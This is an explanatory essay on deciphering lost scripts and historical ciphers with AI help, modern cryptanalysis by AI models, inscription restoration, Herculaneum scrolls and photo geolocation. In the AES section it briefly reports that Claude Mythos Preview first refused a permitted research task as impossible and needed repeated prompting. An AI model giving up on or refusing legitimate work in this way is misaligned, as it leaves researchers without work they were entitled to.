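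Arithmetic reveals a few meanings. One tablet discussed in Levelheads' *Linear A*, an amateur AI-assisted project, lists subtotals of 31 and 65 and one further unit, followed by the word *po-to-ku-ro* and their sum, 97. Other lists end with *ku-ro* and the sum of their entries, so *ku-ro* almost certainly means "total". *Computational methods applied to undeciphered scripts from the Aegean and Cyprus* (Corazza, 2023) describes a computer search for values of the Linear A fraction signs that satisfy a set of constraints.

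Grammar is much harder to recover. Thomas (2020), in *Reflections on Morphology in the Language of the Linear A Libation Formula*, calls the libation formula, a set phrase on stone offering vessels, the richest available source on Linear A grammar. Only a few dozen examples survive, many of them broken. Thomas starts by assuming that the verb comes first and contains many parts that English would express as separate words. Davis (2013), in *Syntax in Linear A*, compares the order of the formula's elements from vessel to vessel. Both approaches are sensible, but Kober had far more changing word endings to compare.

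The linguist Elizabeth Barber worked out in 1974 how much text is needed to prove a decipherment for each kind of script, a calculation related to Shannon's unicity distance. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), she says that there is still too little Linear A text if its language has no known relative, and barely enough if it has one. With less text than the threshold, she adds, nobody can prove or disprove a reading, and her favourite example is a translation of the Phaistos Disc as a double hymn to Zeus and the Minotaur.

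A few proposed translations of Linear A words can be disproved. *Ku-ro*, for example, cannot mean "olive oil", because it appears beside the totals of lists. Other readings become testable only if the person proposing them fixes the sign values and spelling rules, and other people then apply these to a text that person has never seen. New texts appear slowly. *A Fragmentary Libation Table with Inscription in Linear A from Petsophas, Palaikastro* (Knappett, Del Freo and Zurbach, 2025) published a broken example of the libation formula that surveyors had found in 2012. The longest known Linear A inscription was found at Knossos on an ivory object that may be a sceptre, according to Languagehat's *Longest Known Linear A Inscription*. No other text of any length is known in the script of the Phaistos Disc, so proposed readings of the disc cannot be tested this way.

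### Matching words by machine

Researchers first used computers on scripts that people had already deciphered, so they could check the results. In *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (2010), Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Kevin Knight gave a program the Ugaritic texts and a body of Hebrew, but no information about which letters corresponded.

The program assumed that each Ugaritic letter matched only one or a few Hebrew letters, and that words consisted of a stem with optional prefixes and suffixes. It started with a rough table of letter matches, used it to propose Hebrew relatives for Ugaritic words, revised the table to fit those pairs, and repeated the last two steps many times. For example, "three" is *ṯlṯ* in Ugaritic and *šlš* in Hebrew. Pairing them gives the program evidence that *ṯ* matches *š*, which helps it pair other words. It matched 29 of the 30 letters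 correctly and found the right Hebrew relative for 60 percent of the words that have one.

Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Regina Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, replaced the letter table with a neural network that learned how a word in one language tends to be spelled in the other. On its own, the network could pair many lost words with the same Greek or Hebrew word. To prevent this, the researchers treated the matching as a problem of shipping goods at the lowest total cost, where a pairing costs more if the spellings fit badly and each known word can accept only a limited amount. The program solved the shipping problem, trained the network on the resulting pairs, and repeated both steps.

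"Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow" (2019) describes a program that raised the best score on Ugaritic by 5.5 percentage points and found the right Greek relative for 67.3 percent of the Linear B words. Michael Ventris, who deciphered Linear B, couldn't have used the program in the same way. The researchers chose Greek as the language to compare, while Ventris didn't believe the tablets were Greek until the place names forced him to consider it. Their word list also came from modern scholarship on the deciphered script, so they already knew which words had Greek relatives.

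When it is unclear whether two languages are related, the same approach can give a useful negative answer. In *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*, Luo and other colleagues (2021) compared Basque with Iberian, an ancient language of Spain whose script scholars can sound out. They found no strong evidence that the two are related, which agrees with what most specialists think. Štula and Ivanda (2024) review computational methods for the Aegean scripts, none of which has produced an accepted reading of Linear A.

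### Oracle bones

AlphaOracle, an AI system that Chinese researchers described in 2026, works on a script with very strong anchors. Shang dynasty diviners used this early form of Chinese about 3,000 years ago to carve questions and answers on bones and shells. Excavators have found more than 150,000 fragments with at least 4,500 different characters, around 3,000 of them still unread, according to AI Central's *Legible at Last*.

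AlphaOracle draws on a corpus that includes 73,883 ink rubbings, 45,364 scans and 23,755 scholarly studies. It works in the order a specialist would, first comparing a character's shape with others, then examining the inscriptions in which it occurs, then looking for parallels in the classical Chinese literature that later copyists preserved. It proposes a reading with the evidence attached, and a specialist decides whether to accept it.

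Most of the unread characters are rare or damaged, so the system has the least context for the characters specialists most need help with. A fair test would hide characters that scholars have already read and count how many the system recovers. It would also have to hide every study that discusses those characters, or the system could look up the answers.

### The Linear A claim of June 2026

On 16 June 2026, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* reported that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist in New York State, had read Linear A as an extinct Semitic language, a precursor of Hebrew. The post's writer knows him socially. Di Mino started in January and dated his main insight to 22 May. He proposed sounds for 40 signs, 13 of which had no accepted value, and listed 408 words with English translations.

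Di Mino started with the first word of the libation formula, which reads *a-ta-i-\*301-wa-ja* with Linear B's sound values. The number 301 marks a sign that Linear B lacks. He read it as *na*, which gives *na-wa-ya*, and connected this with the Semitic root *n-w-y*, "to dwell". The rest of the formula then looked to him like a Hebrew prayer to a goddess.

Hebrew does have a root meaning "dwell", but it also has *r-w-y* ("drink one's fill"), *q-w-y* ("wait" or "hope") and *ṣ-w-y* ("command"). Any of them could appear in a prayer, and "drink one's fill" suits a drink offering at least as well as "dwell" does. A decipherer could have given the sign whichever consonant the preferred root required.

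The same freedom affects the word list. Linear B's signs distinguish about a dozen consonants, so a three-consonant word can have about 1,700 patterns. Biblical Hebrew alone has very roughly 2,000 roots, and a Semitic reading can also draw on Arabic, Akkadian and Ugaritic. A meaningless three-consonant word would therefore often resemble some root, and if it occurs only once, in a list, the context does little to rule the meaning out. The 408 translations are thus much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

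Cyrus Gordon, an American scholar of Semitic languages, had already argued in 1957 that Linear A was Semitic. One of his best matches was *ku-ro*, which the sums on the tablets show means "total" and which resembles Semitic *kull*, "all". But a chance match of two consonants isn't very rare. If a language has three words that could mean "total", one of them will fit by chance about one time in 50, and scholars have compared Linear A with a dozen languages or more. Another of his matches, for "wine", could be a borrowed word. The Linear B tablets are written in Greek, yet they contain borrowed Semitic words for gold, sesame and a tunic. In the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Is Linear A Semitic?*, a former student of Gordon's blames the rejection of Gordon's theory largely on a prejudice that Semites were not seafarers. Prejudice may have played a part, but the evidence was also thin.

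AI played a modest part in the new claim. Di Mino used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write scripts that searched and cross-referenced the digitised corpus. Stuff South Africa's *Cracking the code* (2026), an article by a doctoral student in computing, originally described his method wrongly. Its correction explains that he made the comparisons with Semitic inscriptions himself. In a forum thread that Frontpage copied, the original poster recalled that Claude had also run about 100,000 simulations to see whether the result could be luck. For that test to be fair, each simulated run would need the same freedom to search that Di Mino had when he looked through roots and possible values until something fitted.

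AI Clambake said that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work. Neither group seems to have published a verdict by early October, and the detailed objections so far come mostly from amateurs. One commenter on the thread noted that Linear A already has a sign for *na*. That doesn't rule out a second one, because Linear B has a few extra signs for similar syllables, but Di Mino would have to explain how the two differed. In another discussion, between Dr. Bob, Lvxferre and Coelacanth, the most useful demand was for regular sound changes. Latin *ct* becomes Italian *tt* in word after word, as in *octo* and *otto*, and a real ancestor or cousin of Hebrew should show similar patterns throughout the 408 words.

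Barber raised a further difficulty in 2023. In Semitic languages, the consonants carry the basic meaning, while the vowels between them change with the grammar. Each Linear A sign combines a consonant with a vowel, so a single root would appear in several different spellings. She concluded that a proof would therefore need more text than we have in Linear A.

Specialists can check part of the claim without new excavations. Di Mino also says he has found the sounds of five Linear B signs that nobody could read. Linear B has plenty of text in a known language, so specialists can put his five values into tablets he didn't use and see whether Greek words or known names appear.

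### The record

| | Linear B, 1952 | Ugaritic, 1929–30 | Linear A claim, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | Several thousand clay tablets, most of them broken | A few dozen published tablets and some inscribed axes | About 7,500 signs, and above all one prayer formula |
| Background knowledge | Kober's sets of endings; Cretan place names; a later script from Cyprus; Greek | Hebrew and other Semitic languages | Linear B's sound values; Semitic languages |
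| Labour or computing | Years of sorting by hand | Three scholars, about a year | One person, about five months, with scripts written by Claude Code |
| Check | A newly found tablet with pictures of the vessels it listed | Recognisable words, then a scribe's list of letters with Babylonian equivalents | None published |

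## What can AI systems now read in old ciphers and damaged texts?

Specialists have not yet published a verdict on the Linear A claim, partly because a wrong reading of a lost script can look plausible. A proposed solution to a cipher is easier to check, because a wrong key almost never gives sensible text. In September 2026, people with little or no codebreaking experience began giving old ciphers to general-purpose AI models, and several got readable messages back.

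### An Enigma message with a missing letter

Frode Weierud's website, Crypto Cellar Research, publishes German wartime messages, including some that nobody has broken. In *The MVUEH Break*, Weierud (2026) describes how Carter Leffer wrote to him on 15 September to ask whether a solution was right. Leffer had told GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to try to break any of the unbroken messages on the site. The model chose MVUEH, an 82-letter message of 10 July 1941 to the supply staff of the SS division Totenkopf. Every attempt to break it since 2005 had failed.

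Alex Shovkoplyas solved the next message in the log, number 173, in 2017. GPT-6 Astra treated the two messages as possibly related and chose the repeated place name ROSENOW ROSENOW as a crib. It wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the bombe, and found the key within two days. The sender says he is in Rosenow and asks for his marching route and an immediate reply by radio. Message 173 has almost the same text.

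The likeness should have made MVUEH easy to break after 2017, but the sender had typed BTTE instead of BITTE ("please"), so almost every letter stood one place earlier than in message 173. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days* includes the ciphertext. A codebreaker who lined up the whole text of message 173 with it would find a G under a G at the 24th place. Enigma never enciphers a letter as itself, so the codebreaker would rightly reject that alignment and might then drop the idea. A short crib can be shifted to allow for the missing letter. The 14 letters of ROSENOW ROSENOW could start at 69 places, and the same rule excludes 35 of them.

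Weierud gives other reasons why earlier attempts may have failed. The copy of the ciphertext on his site contained several errors, and the left-hand wheel moved during the message, which is rare. Even the wheel order differed from that in the day's other keys. He thinks a human researcher would have needed weeks or months to do what the model did in two days. He also writes that the model worked "entirely on its own", but he hasn't seen all the logs, so that judgement depends partly on Leffer's account.

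The break inspired another, which Weierud reported in a comment under Schneier's *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026). He wrote that on 20 September someone had broken a 63-letter message of 31 July 1941 with the help of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. The crib was XHARTJENSTEINX, a very common signature in this traffic. He doesn't say who did it or how much of the work the model did.

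### A keyword used before its time

In 1918 the German army used a cipher called ADFGVX. The clerk found each letter in a six-by-six grid and replaced it with two letters marking its row and column. He then wrote these pairs in rows under a keyword and sent the columns in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters, which separated the two letters of most pairs.

In *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, the blogger prinz (2026) reports a solution to a 170-symbol (85-letter) message of 27 November 1918. The model used the keyword TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG ("troop movement"), which J. Rives Childs had documented in his book on German military ciphers. According to the model, the Germans used this keyword from 9 December, so earlier solvers may not have tried it on a message sent twelve days before.

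The German has two small errors. EINLIEG is evidently *einlief* ("arrived"), and a date that should probably be the 24th begins with an S. The rest is clear and says that an English cruiser has reached Sevastopol and that an allied squadron will follow on the 26th. The model then looked up the log of the cruiser HMS Canterbury, which records that the ship reached Sevastopol on 24 November and that an allied squadron arrived on the 26th. The log is a strong check because it is independent of the cipher. prinz knew of no earlier solution but doesn't give the prompt or the running time, so it's hard to say how much guidance the model had.

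### The letter to Marmont

In March 1809, as Austria prepared for war, Napoleon ordered his stepson Eugène de Beauharnais to send a coded letter briefing General Auguste de Marmont, whose troops were cut off in Dalmatia. Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne who had never tried a historical cipher, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of the letter, according to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*. The image was a poor scan of a reproduction in a 1969 French army journal.

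The model first had to decide which hand-drawn marks were the same sign. It counted about 1,300 marks and 155 different signs, far more than an alphabet needs, because the cipher gives common letters such as E several signs each, which hides how often they occur. The model then found a partial key, compiled by the historian Daniel Tant, that gave the values of 33 signs. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, nobody had connected that key with this letter before.

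The model wrote a simulated annealing program to decipher the remaining signs. Such a program starts with an arbitrary assignment of letters to signs, changes it slightly and checks whether the result looks more like French. It keeps improvements and, early on, some changes for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre answer. To judge what looked like French, the model used texts that included works by Hugo and Dumas and Marmont's memoirs, according to Do Rzeczy's *AI odczytała tajne pismo Napoleona. Ludziom nie udało się przez 200 lat*. The model found that 29 of the signs stood for whole words.

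A language model can easily invent plausible French, but here each sign must keep the same value through all 24 lines. Church published a script that regenerates the reading from the signs, so anyone can check this. The letter also completes a sentence that historians had only in part. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* reports that the printed version of Napoleon's order breaks off after saying that Marmont must not be held back by "a handful of", and the deciphered letter goes on to mention "a gathering of rabble". The model could have found the printed part online, but presumably not the ending.

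Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps a well-known list of unsolved ciphers on his website Cryptiana, reviewed the solution and marked the letter as solved. The six hours in the headlines are the model's running time. Church spent several evenings on the project, according to Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026).

### Urquhart's royalist prayers

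Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish writer and supporter of the exiled Charles II, ended a 1653 book with two rows of 32 numbers, called the Cyphral Distich. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes giving an Anthropic model the open task of solving an unsolved cipher. Jaff told it to read about the mathematical problems that Fable models had solved, said a cipher should be easy in comparison, and asked it to avoid ciphers that could support many answers or had already defeated thousands of people. Other models had produced no verified solution in months of similar attempts.

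Claude Fable 5.1 chose the distich and solved it in 44 minutes without further help. It noticed that the numbers come directly after 32 numbered paragraphs, and that Urquhart emphasizes the number 32. The first number in each row gives the position of a word in the first paragraph, the second number a word in the second paragraph, and so on. The first letters of these words spell "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", followed by a second line of 32 letters that ends in "land".

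Earlier solvers had looked for an alphabet of numbers, which doesn't exist. With the paragraphs as the key, the only unknown is the rule for using them. Even if the model had considered a million rules, choosing among them would take only 20 bits, while 64 letters of English supply about 205 bits of redundancy. A wrong rule would therefore practically never produce a rhyming prayer for the king whom Urquhart supported. Jaff notes that one letter depends on counting the Latin phrase *hinc inde* as a single word, which barely weakens the evidence.

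The model also claimed to have solved a longer cipher of 285 numbers in Urquhart's *The Jewel* (1652), with pages in place of paragraphs. This solution is less tidy, and nine letters in its fifth line make no sense. Of the 275 numbers the model could test against the text, 231 point exactly to the right word and 44 miss by one to three words, which the model attributed to details such as hyphenated words. From the 159th number onward, every number refers to the page before the one expected.

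Some commenters on Schneier on Security's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) doubted the solution. They asked which printing of the book carries the cipher and whether the model's tendency to make things up should count against it. One pointed out that a 1652 copy in Glasgow has continuous page numbers, so a printer's slip in the numbering can't explain the shift. But Urquhart could have used one page twice by mistake, as the model suggested. The adjustments are also too few to have produced the poem. Specifying which 44 numbers to move, and by how much, takes fewer than 300 bits, while 275 letters of English provide about 880 bits of evidence. The poem as a whole is almost certainly right, though the nine letters remain unread.

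### Was there enough text?

The table compares the length of each message with its unicity distance. The estimates assume 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, except the higher Enigma figure, which assumes 2.

| Message | Length | Length needed | What the solver had to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVUEH | 82 letters | 21 to 34 | An Enigma setting |
| Enigma message of 31 July 1941 | 63 letters | 21 to 34 | An Enigma setting |
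| ADFGVX message | 85 letters | About 61 | A random grid and the order of 19 columns |
| Letter to Marmont | About 1,300 signs | About 230 | A letter for each of 155 signs |
| Cyphral Distich | 64 letters | About 6 | One rule out of a million |

Every message was long enough to solve, so the solvers lacked labour or the right idea. The ADFGVX message was the closest to being too short. But the model took the message's keyword from a book, and choosing from even a thousand documented keywords takes only ten bits of information, or about three letters of text.

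The formula gives an average for the whole key, so individual signs can remain uncertain. Five signs in the letter to Marmont occur only once and are still ambiguous.

Some enciphered texts are too short for any model to solve, but a second document sometimes makes them readable. Tomokiyo's blog, Cryptiana (2026), gives an example from February. A French ambassador's letter from 1574 had an enciphered paragraph that was perhaps too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov found a 1578 letter in the same cipher with the plaintext written in the margin, and used it to reconstruct the key.

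### What changed in 2026

Specialist programs were solving historical ciphers well before this. In the late 2010s Nada Aldarrab, Kevin Knight and Beáta Megyesi used one to read the Borg cipher, a book of about 400 pages in the Vatican Library that turned out to contain medical recipes in Latin. However, such programs usually needed an expert to transcribe the signs, choose the method and correct the output. Hiru News describes how Michelle Waldispühl, a scholar who knew old German, worked back and forth with the software at length on a letter from the Thirty Years' War, whose writer had used up to eight symbols for E.

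General-purpose models now do most of these jobs themselves. They performed less well earlier in the year, and in February Tomokiyo noted that an AI had failed a simple puzzle, taken from a television series, that hid a word in the exponents of a number's prime factors. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o could solve selected typical examples of encrypted postcards, which usually have simple substitution ciphers.

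By October Tomokiyo was calling 2026 "a turning point" and said that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’*, 2026). In April the list had still included three ciphers from letters to or from the emperor Charles V (Cryptiana, 2026). He thought some hard problems could last for years because AI has less related material to work with on them. This fits the cases above, which depended on a neighbouring message, a published keyword, a partial key and the book that contained the cipher.

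It's hard to work out a success rate from these stories because people announce solutions but rarely failures, and the models often chose their own targets. Jaff steered Claude Fable 5.1 away from Kryptos K4 because he thought it might be too hard. Church, who says he needed to learn very little, told AFP that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". He thinks many old ciphers remain unsolved because historians have more important things to do, and the margins in the table suggest he is right.

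### Modern ciphers

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best known attacks on two modern cryptographic designs. One was HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents meant to resist quantum computers. A HAWK public key in principle contains everything an attacker needs to find the secret key, which is protected only by the amount of computing needed to find it.

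HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers already knew that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Mythos Preview found one, which cut the estimated number of operations needed to attack the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from an Anthropic researcher who was not an expert on lattices.

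Anyone can check the result by running the published code. According to Cryptopolitan, it recovers a key for this smallest version, which is meant for testing, in under four hours on a 96-core server. For HAWK-512, a version people might actually use, the attack reduces the number of operations needed from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. A billion computers, each doing a billion operations a second, would still take about ten million years.

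The other target was AES with a 128-bit key, which scrambles each block of text in ten rounds. The attack works on a simplified version with seven. Like others of its kind, it stores a huge table of intermediate results and then looks for matches, which saves time but uses more memory. Attackers previously had to guess one byte and repeat the search for all 256 values. Mythos Preview devised a "fingerprint" of the intermediate results that is the same whatever that byte is, so the attacker can skip the guess. Calculating the fingerprint takes extra work, but with other savings the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before.

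At first the model refused to try, calling the task impossible. A researcher at Anthropic replied that models tend to give up and need a lot of prompting. After more encouragement, including a request not to switch to an easier cipher, the model found the idea in about three days and refined it over several more. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct, because nobody can run this attack. It assumes the attacker can have 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) texts of their choice enciphered. In theory two blocks would be enough, but the attack uses a vast amount of data to reduce the computing needed.

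The cryptographer Matthew Green stressed in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that nobody uses HAWK yet and that attacking it still takes exponential time. He added that the attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme closer to becoming a standard. But HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review, and doubling the size of its keys to restore their strength would remove much of its appeal.

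In October Anthropic used an internal Claude model to trace the origin of five numbers from which the US National Security Agency had generated widely used encryption curves. Some people had suspected for more than 25 years that the agency had chosen the numbers to hide a weakness. According to TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'*, the model took less than 30 minutes and found no sign of a hidden weakness.

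### Missing letters in inscriptions

A codebreaker can test a guess against the ciphertext, but a historian filling a hole in a broken inscription has no such test because the stone with the letters is gone. The historian can rely only on the surviving words and similar inscriptions.

A restoration model learns from complete texts with some letters hidden. It gives a probability to every possible letter in each gap, and training adjusts it to make the true letters more probable. After training on tens of thousands of inscriptions, it has learned the set phrases that stonecutters used. For example, if SENATVS POPVLVSQVE comes before a gap of seven letters, the gap almost certainly held ROMANVS. Identifying seven letters chosen at random from the 23 of the Latin alphabet would take about 32 bits of information, and the phrase supplies nearly all of it. If the gap held the name of the man who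 paid for the monument, the model could only suggest common names of the right length.

Ithaca, a model that researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published in 2022, fills gaps in damaged ancient Greek inscriptions. In a test on artificial gaps, its first suggestion was right 62 percent of the time. Historians working alone were right 25 percent of the time, and historians who could see Ithaca's suggestions were right 72 percent of the time. To date a text, the model compares its wording and spelling with those of dated inscriptions and assigns a probability to each decade. Its dates were off by about 30 years on average.

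Its successor Aeneas (2025) was trained on about 176,000 Latin inscriptions. Its top 20 suggestions included the right answer 73 percent of the time for gaps of up to ten letters, and 58 percent of the time when the length of the gap was unknown. This is a much easier test than Ithaca's. Aeneas assigned inscriptions to the correct Roman province 72 percent of the time and dated them to within about 13 years. It also retrieves similar inscriptions, which were a useful starting point in 90 percent of cases in a trial with 23 historians.

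The researchers checked these dates against dates that scholars had assigned. If scholars have misdated a whole group of inscriptions, the model will have learned the mistake, and its wrong dates will count as correct.

Other models transcribe documents that are intact but tedious to read. A project at Notre Dame in Paris trained a system on the cathedral's medieval registers, and The Straits Times reports that it recognises between 88 and 94 percent of characters across 14,600 pages. At 90 percent accuracy, if errors are independent, the system would transcribe an eight-letter name correctly less than half the time, so a search for names has to accept near matches.

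### Ink inside sealed scrolls

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of carbon that fall apart when anyone unrolls them. X-rays can show the layers inside, but the ink is hard to see because it is also mostly carbon and has nearly the same density as the papyrus.

Researchers first scan the scroll in three dimensions at very high resolution. They then trace each layer of papyrus through the scan and flatten it digitally into a sheet. A neural network examines small blocks of the scan along the sheet and estimates whether each contains ink. It learned to recognize ink partly from detached fragments, where infrared photographs show the writing, and partly from a faint cracked texture that a contestant in the Vesuvius Challenge spotted by eye. The competition, which began in 2023, produced its first word that October, *porphyras* ("purple").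 Early the next year, its main prize went to three people who revealed about 2,000 letters, roughly 5 percent of one scroll.

The network processes one area smaller than a letter at a time and has no model of the Greek language, so it can't turn a smudge into a likely word as a restoration model might. If its separate predictions of ink form letters, and the letters form Greek words, the text is very probably real. Papyrologists read the images without knowing in advance what they should contain.

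In June 2026 researchers in Italy announced the first complete virtual unrolling of a scroll, PHerc. 1667, which is a treatise on ethics. Even in a completely unrolled scroll, some letters can remain illegible, and scholars have to fill the gaps by judgement.

### The record

| | MVUEH, 2026 | Letter to Marmont, 2026 | HAWK-256, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | 82 letters of ciphertext, some of them miscopied | A poor scan of about 1,300 signs | A public key |
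| Background knowledge | Enigma's wiring; the text of message 173 | A partial key for 33 signs; French prose of the period | The design of HAWK; earlier research on lattice symmetries |
| Labour or computing | Two days of GPT-6 Astra, with a bombe it wrote | About six hours of GPT-6 Astra and several of Church's evenings | About 60 hours and $100,000 of Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance |
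| Check | Readable German, nearly identical to message 173 | Consistent French, a script that anyone can run, and the end of a broken-off sentence | Code that recovers the secret key |

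## How is a photograph traced to the place where it was taken?

Geolocation means finding the place where someone took a photograph or video. Journalists use it to check whether footage of a killing or a protest comes from where people say it does. *Investigative geolocation*, a guide from the European Broadcasting Union, describes it as a way of turning an assertion into a fact that others can verify.

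The world has about 149 million square kilometres of land, or roughly 15 billion 100-metre squares. Picking out one of them takes about 34 bits of information. Learning that a photograph was taken in Tajikistan, which has about a thousandth of the world's land, provides ten of those bits and leaves some 14 million squares. Satellites have photographed nearly all of them, so most of the work is reducing the number of places to compare with the photograph.

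### Narrowing the search

Investigators start by listing the details that differ from one region to another. The script on a sign rules out most countries, even if the investigator can't read it. Exposing the Invisible, a series of guides for investigators, points out that a number plate can identify the country and the area code in a shop's phone number can identify the city. If nothing in the picture is legible, investigators use road markings, electricity poles, plants, roofs and the skyline.

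The people best at tracing photographs to places may be players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which they mark on a map where a random Google Street View scene was photographed. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, placed one country road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus suggested northern Portugal or Galicia, the Spanish region next to it. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia. The house and trees fitted both sides of the border, so seeing more like them would not have helped him choose. Casapu looks at poles and roads first because a country often uses the same ones everywhere.

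Aric Toler of Bellingcat, a group that investigates with publicly available material, divides clues into big-picture details and micro-details. PetaPixel's *A Russian Missile Crew Was Geolocated From Just This Photo* (2022) reports how his team used both on a picture from an anonymous sender, who said it showed a Russian defence ministry site in Moscow. The team searched satellite images for big-picture details that are visible from above, such as a flight of steps with three sides. It could then confirm the match with micro-details that few other buildings share, such as the pattern on a wall.

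### A burial in Tajikistan

In May 2022 Telegram users shared a short video and a photograph of mourners on a mountainside beside a row of shrouded bodies. According to the accompanying text, the burial was in the Rushon district of Tajikistan, and government troops had killed these people during a crackdown in Gorno-Badakhshan, a remote region in the east of the country. Bellingcat's *More than Mountaineering* (2023) explains how an investigator found the spot.

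The mourners in the pictures wore anoraks and trainers, so the burial was probably in the foothills. Street View didn't cover the area, and Google Earth showed the mountains too smoothly to compare with the pictures. But people there bury their dead within hours, so the burial was probably near Rushon village, where investigators had traced earlier videos of shrouded bodies. According to posts, it was east of the village.

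The investigator took a map of that area with contour lines every ten metres and crossed out the ground that was too steep or too flat. This left patches of sloping ground with a view uphill to a line of peaks. The investigator then used PeakVisor, a hiking app that draws the view from any point on a map, to look for three features from the pictures: a peak with a warty outline, a slope running diagonally across the foreground, and a jagged ridge on the right. Because the view changes fastest with height, the investigator searched along routes that crossed as many contour lines as possible. After some failures, all three features appeared together at a point in the Bartang Valley.

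The investigator then measured the distance to Hanim Mountain, 17.3 kilometres away, to check that a small nearby hill had not been mistaken for a large distant mountain. The app's outline of the skyline also matched the photograph well when laid over it. Satellite images showed a patch of disturbed ground on 23 May, 176 metres from the point. In the app, the distant peaks matched the photograph from both places, but the foreground slope matched much better from the patch.

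An analyst can locate a camera more precisely from nearby objects than from distant ones, because the direction of nearby objects changes more when the camera moves. Moving 176 metres sideways shifts the direction of a mountain 17 kilometres away by about half a degree, but it shifts the direction of a rock 200 metres away by about 40 degrees. The analyst can therefore use the peaks to find the right hillside, then the foreground to find the right spot on it.

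Bellingcat gives the time of the pictures as 17:53 UTC on 28 May. It was then almost eleven at night in Tajikistan, yet the pictures show distant mountains, so this is presumably when somebody posted them. If they were taken earlier, that would also explain how the ground could have been disturbed five days before that date. The investigator looked for disturbed ground only near the first point, so finding some there is weaker evidence than finding it in a search of the whole district. The better match in the foreground is stronger evidence. The disturbed ground and the foreground match together make the location quite secure, but they don't show who killed the people in the shrouds.

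### Working from shadows

Suppose a photograph shows an upright post three metres tall on level ground, with a shadow four metres long. The sun's height above the horizon depends only on the ratio of the two:

tan(sun's height) = 3 / 4, so the sun's height is 36.9°

If it was noon by the sun, and the shadow pointed north, the latitude follows from the date:

latitude = 90° − sun's height + sun's declination

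The declination is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead that day. It is zero at the equinoxes, 23.4° in late June and −23.4° in late December. On 20 March, the post would be at 53.1° north, level with the English Midlands. On 21 December it would be at 29.7°, level with Houston, and on 21 June at 76.5°, in northern Greenland. Without a date, an analyst can learn very little from the shadow about where the post is.

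At other times of day, investigators can use a more general rule. At every moment the sun is directly overhead at one point on Earth, and it appears one degree lower in the sky for every degree of distance from that point, or about 111 kilometres. If the sun is 36.9° above the horizon, the photographer is 53.1 degrees, or about 5,900 kilometres, from that point. At 12:00 UTC on 20 March the point is in the Gulf of Guinea, off West Africa, and a circle of that radius around it runs through both Boston in Lincolnshire and Macapá in northern Brazil. The shadow would point north in Boston and west in Macapá, where it is nine in the morning, so an investigator who can work out the shadow's compass direction can choose between them.

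If the shadow were really 4.2 metres long, the circle would move by about 150 kilometres, so a shadow can show whether a photograph was taken in England or Spain, but not in which town.

Sunset times can be used in the same way. Al-Bab (2021), a website mainly about the Arab world, describes a photograph of aircraft queuing for take-off under a low sun, posted at 5.24 pm on 4 March. The sun set in London at 5.47 pm that day, and a distinctive roof in the background turned out to be that of Terminal 2 at Heathrow. The roof provided most of the evidence for the location, because in early March the day is nearly the same length almost everywhere. In New York, for example, the sun set at about 5.50 pm local time. The sunset favours London only if the investigator knows which time zone the 5.24 refers to.

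Investigators often know the place already and want the time. The Global Investigative Journalism Network quotes the investigator Benjamin Strick comparing a man in a video to a sundial, whose shadow indicates the time. Strick's team also narrowed down the year of an attack in Cameroon using a building that was missing in 2014 and present in 2016.

Shadows can also reveal objects that are hard to see from above. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* describes a geolocation that took Bellingcat 19 months, part of its work on the airliner that a missile brought down over Ukraine in July 2014. The investigators were looking for a water tower seen in a video, but most satellite images showed nothing useful. Then they found a black-and-white image from 2012 in which the tower cast a long shadow with the right outline.

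### Comparing with millions of photographs

In 2008 James Hays, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and Alexei Efros published Im2GPS, the first attempt to locate photographs by machine learning. They collected six million photographs with known coordinates from the picture-sharing site Flickr. The program found the ones most like a new picture in overall layout and similar features, and used their locations to estimate where it was taken. The matches didn't need to show the same building. In a 2026 lecture at Georgia Tech, where he now works, Hays paired a scene in Lyon with one in Paris, 380 kilometres away, a match that would still give the right country.

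Later systems divided the map into cells and trained a neural network to predict which cell a photograph came from. Lukas Haas and colleagues at Stanford University published one such system, PIGEON, in 2023. They trained it largely on Street View scenes and reported that it beat the best GeoGuessr players.

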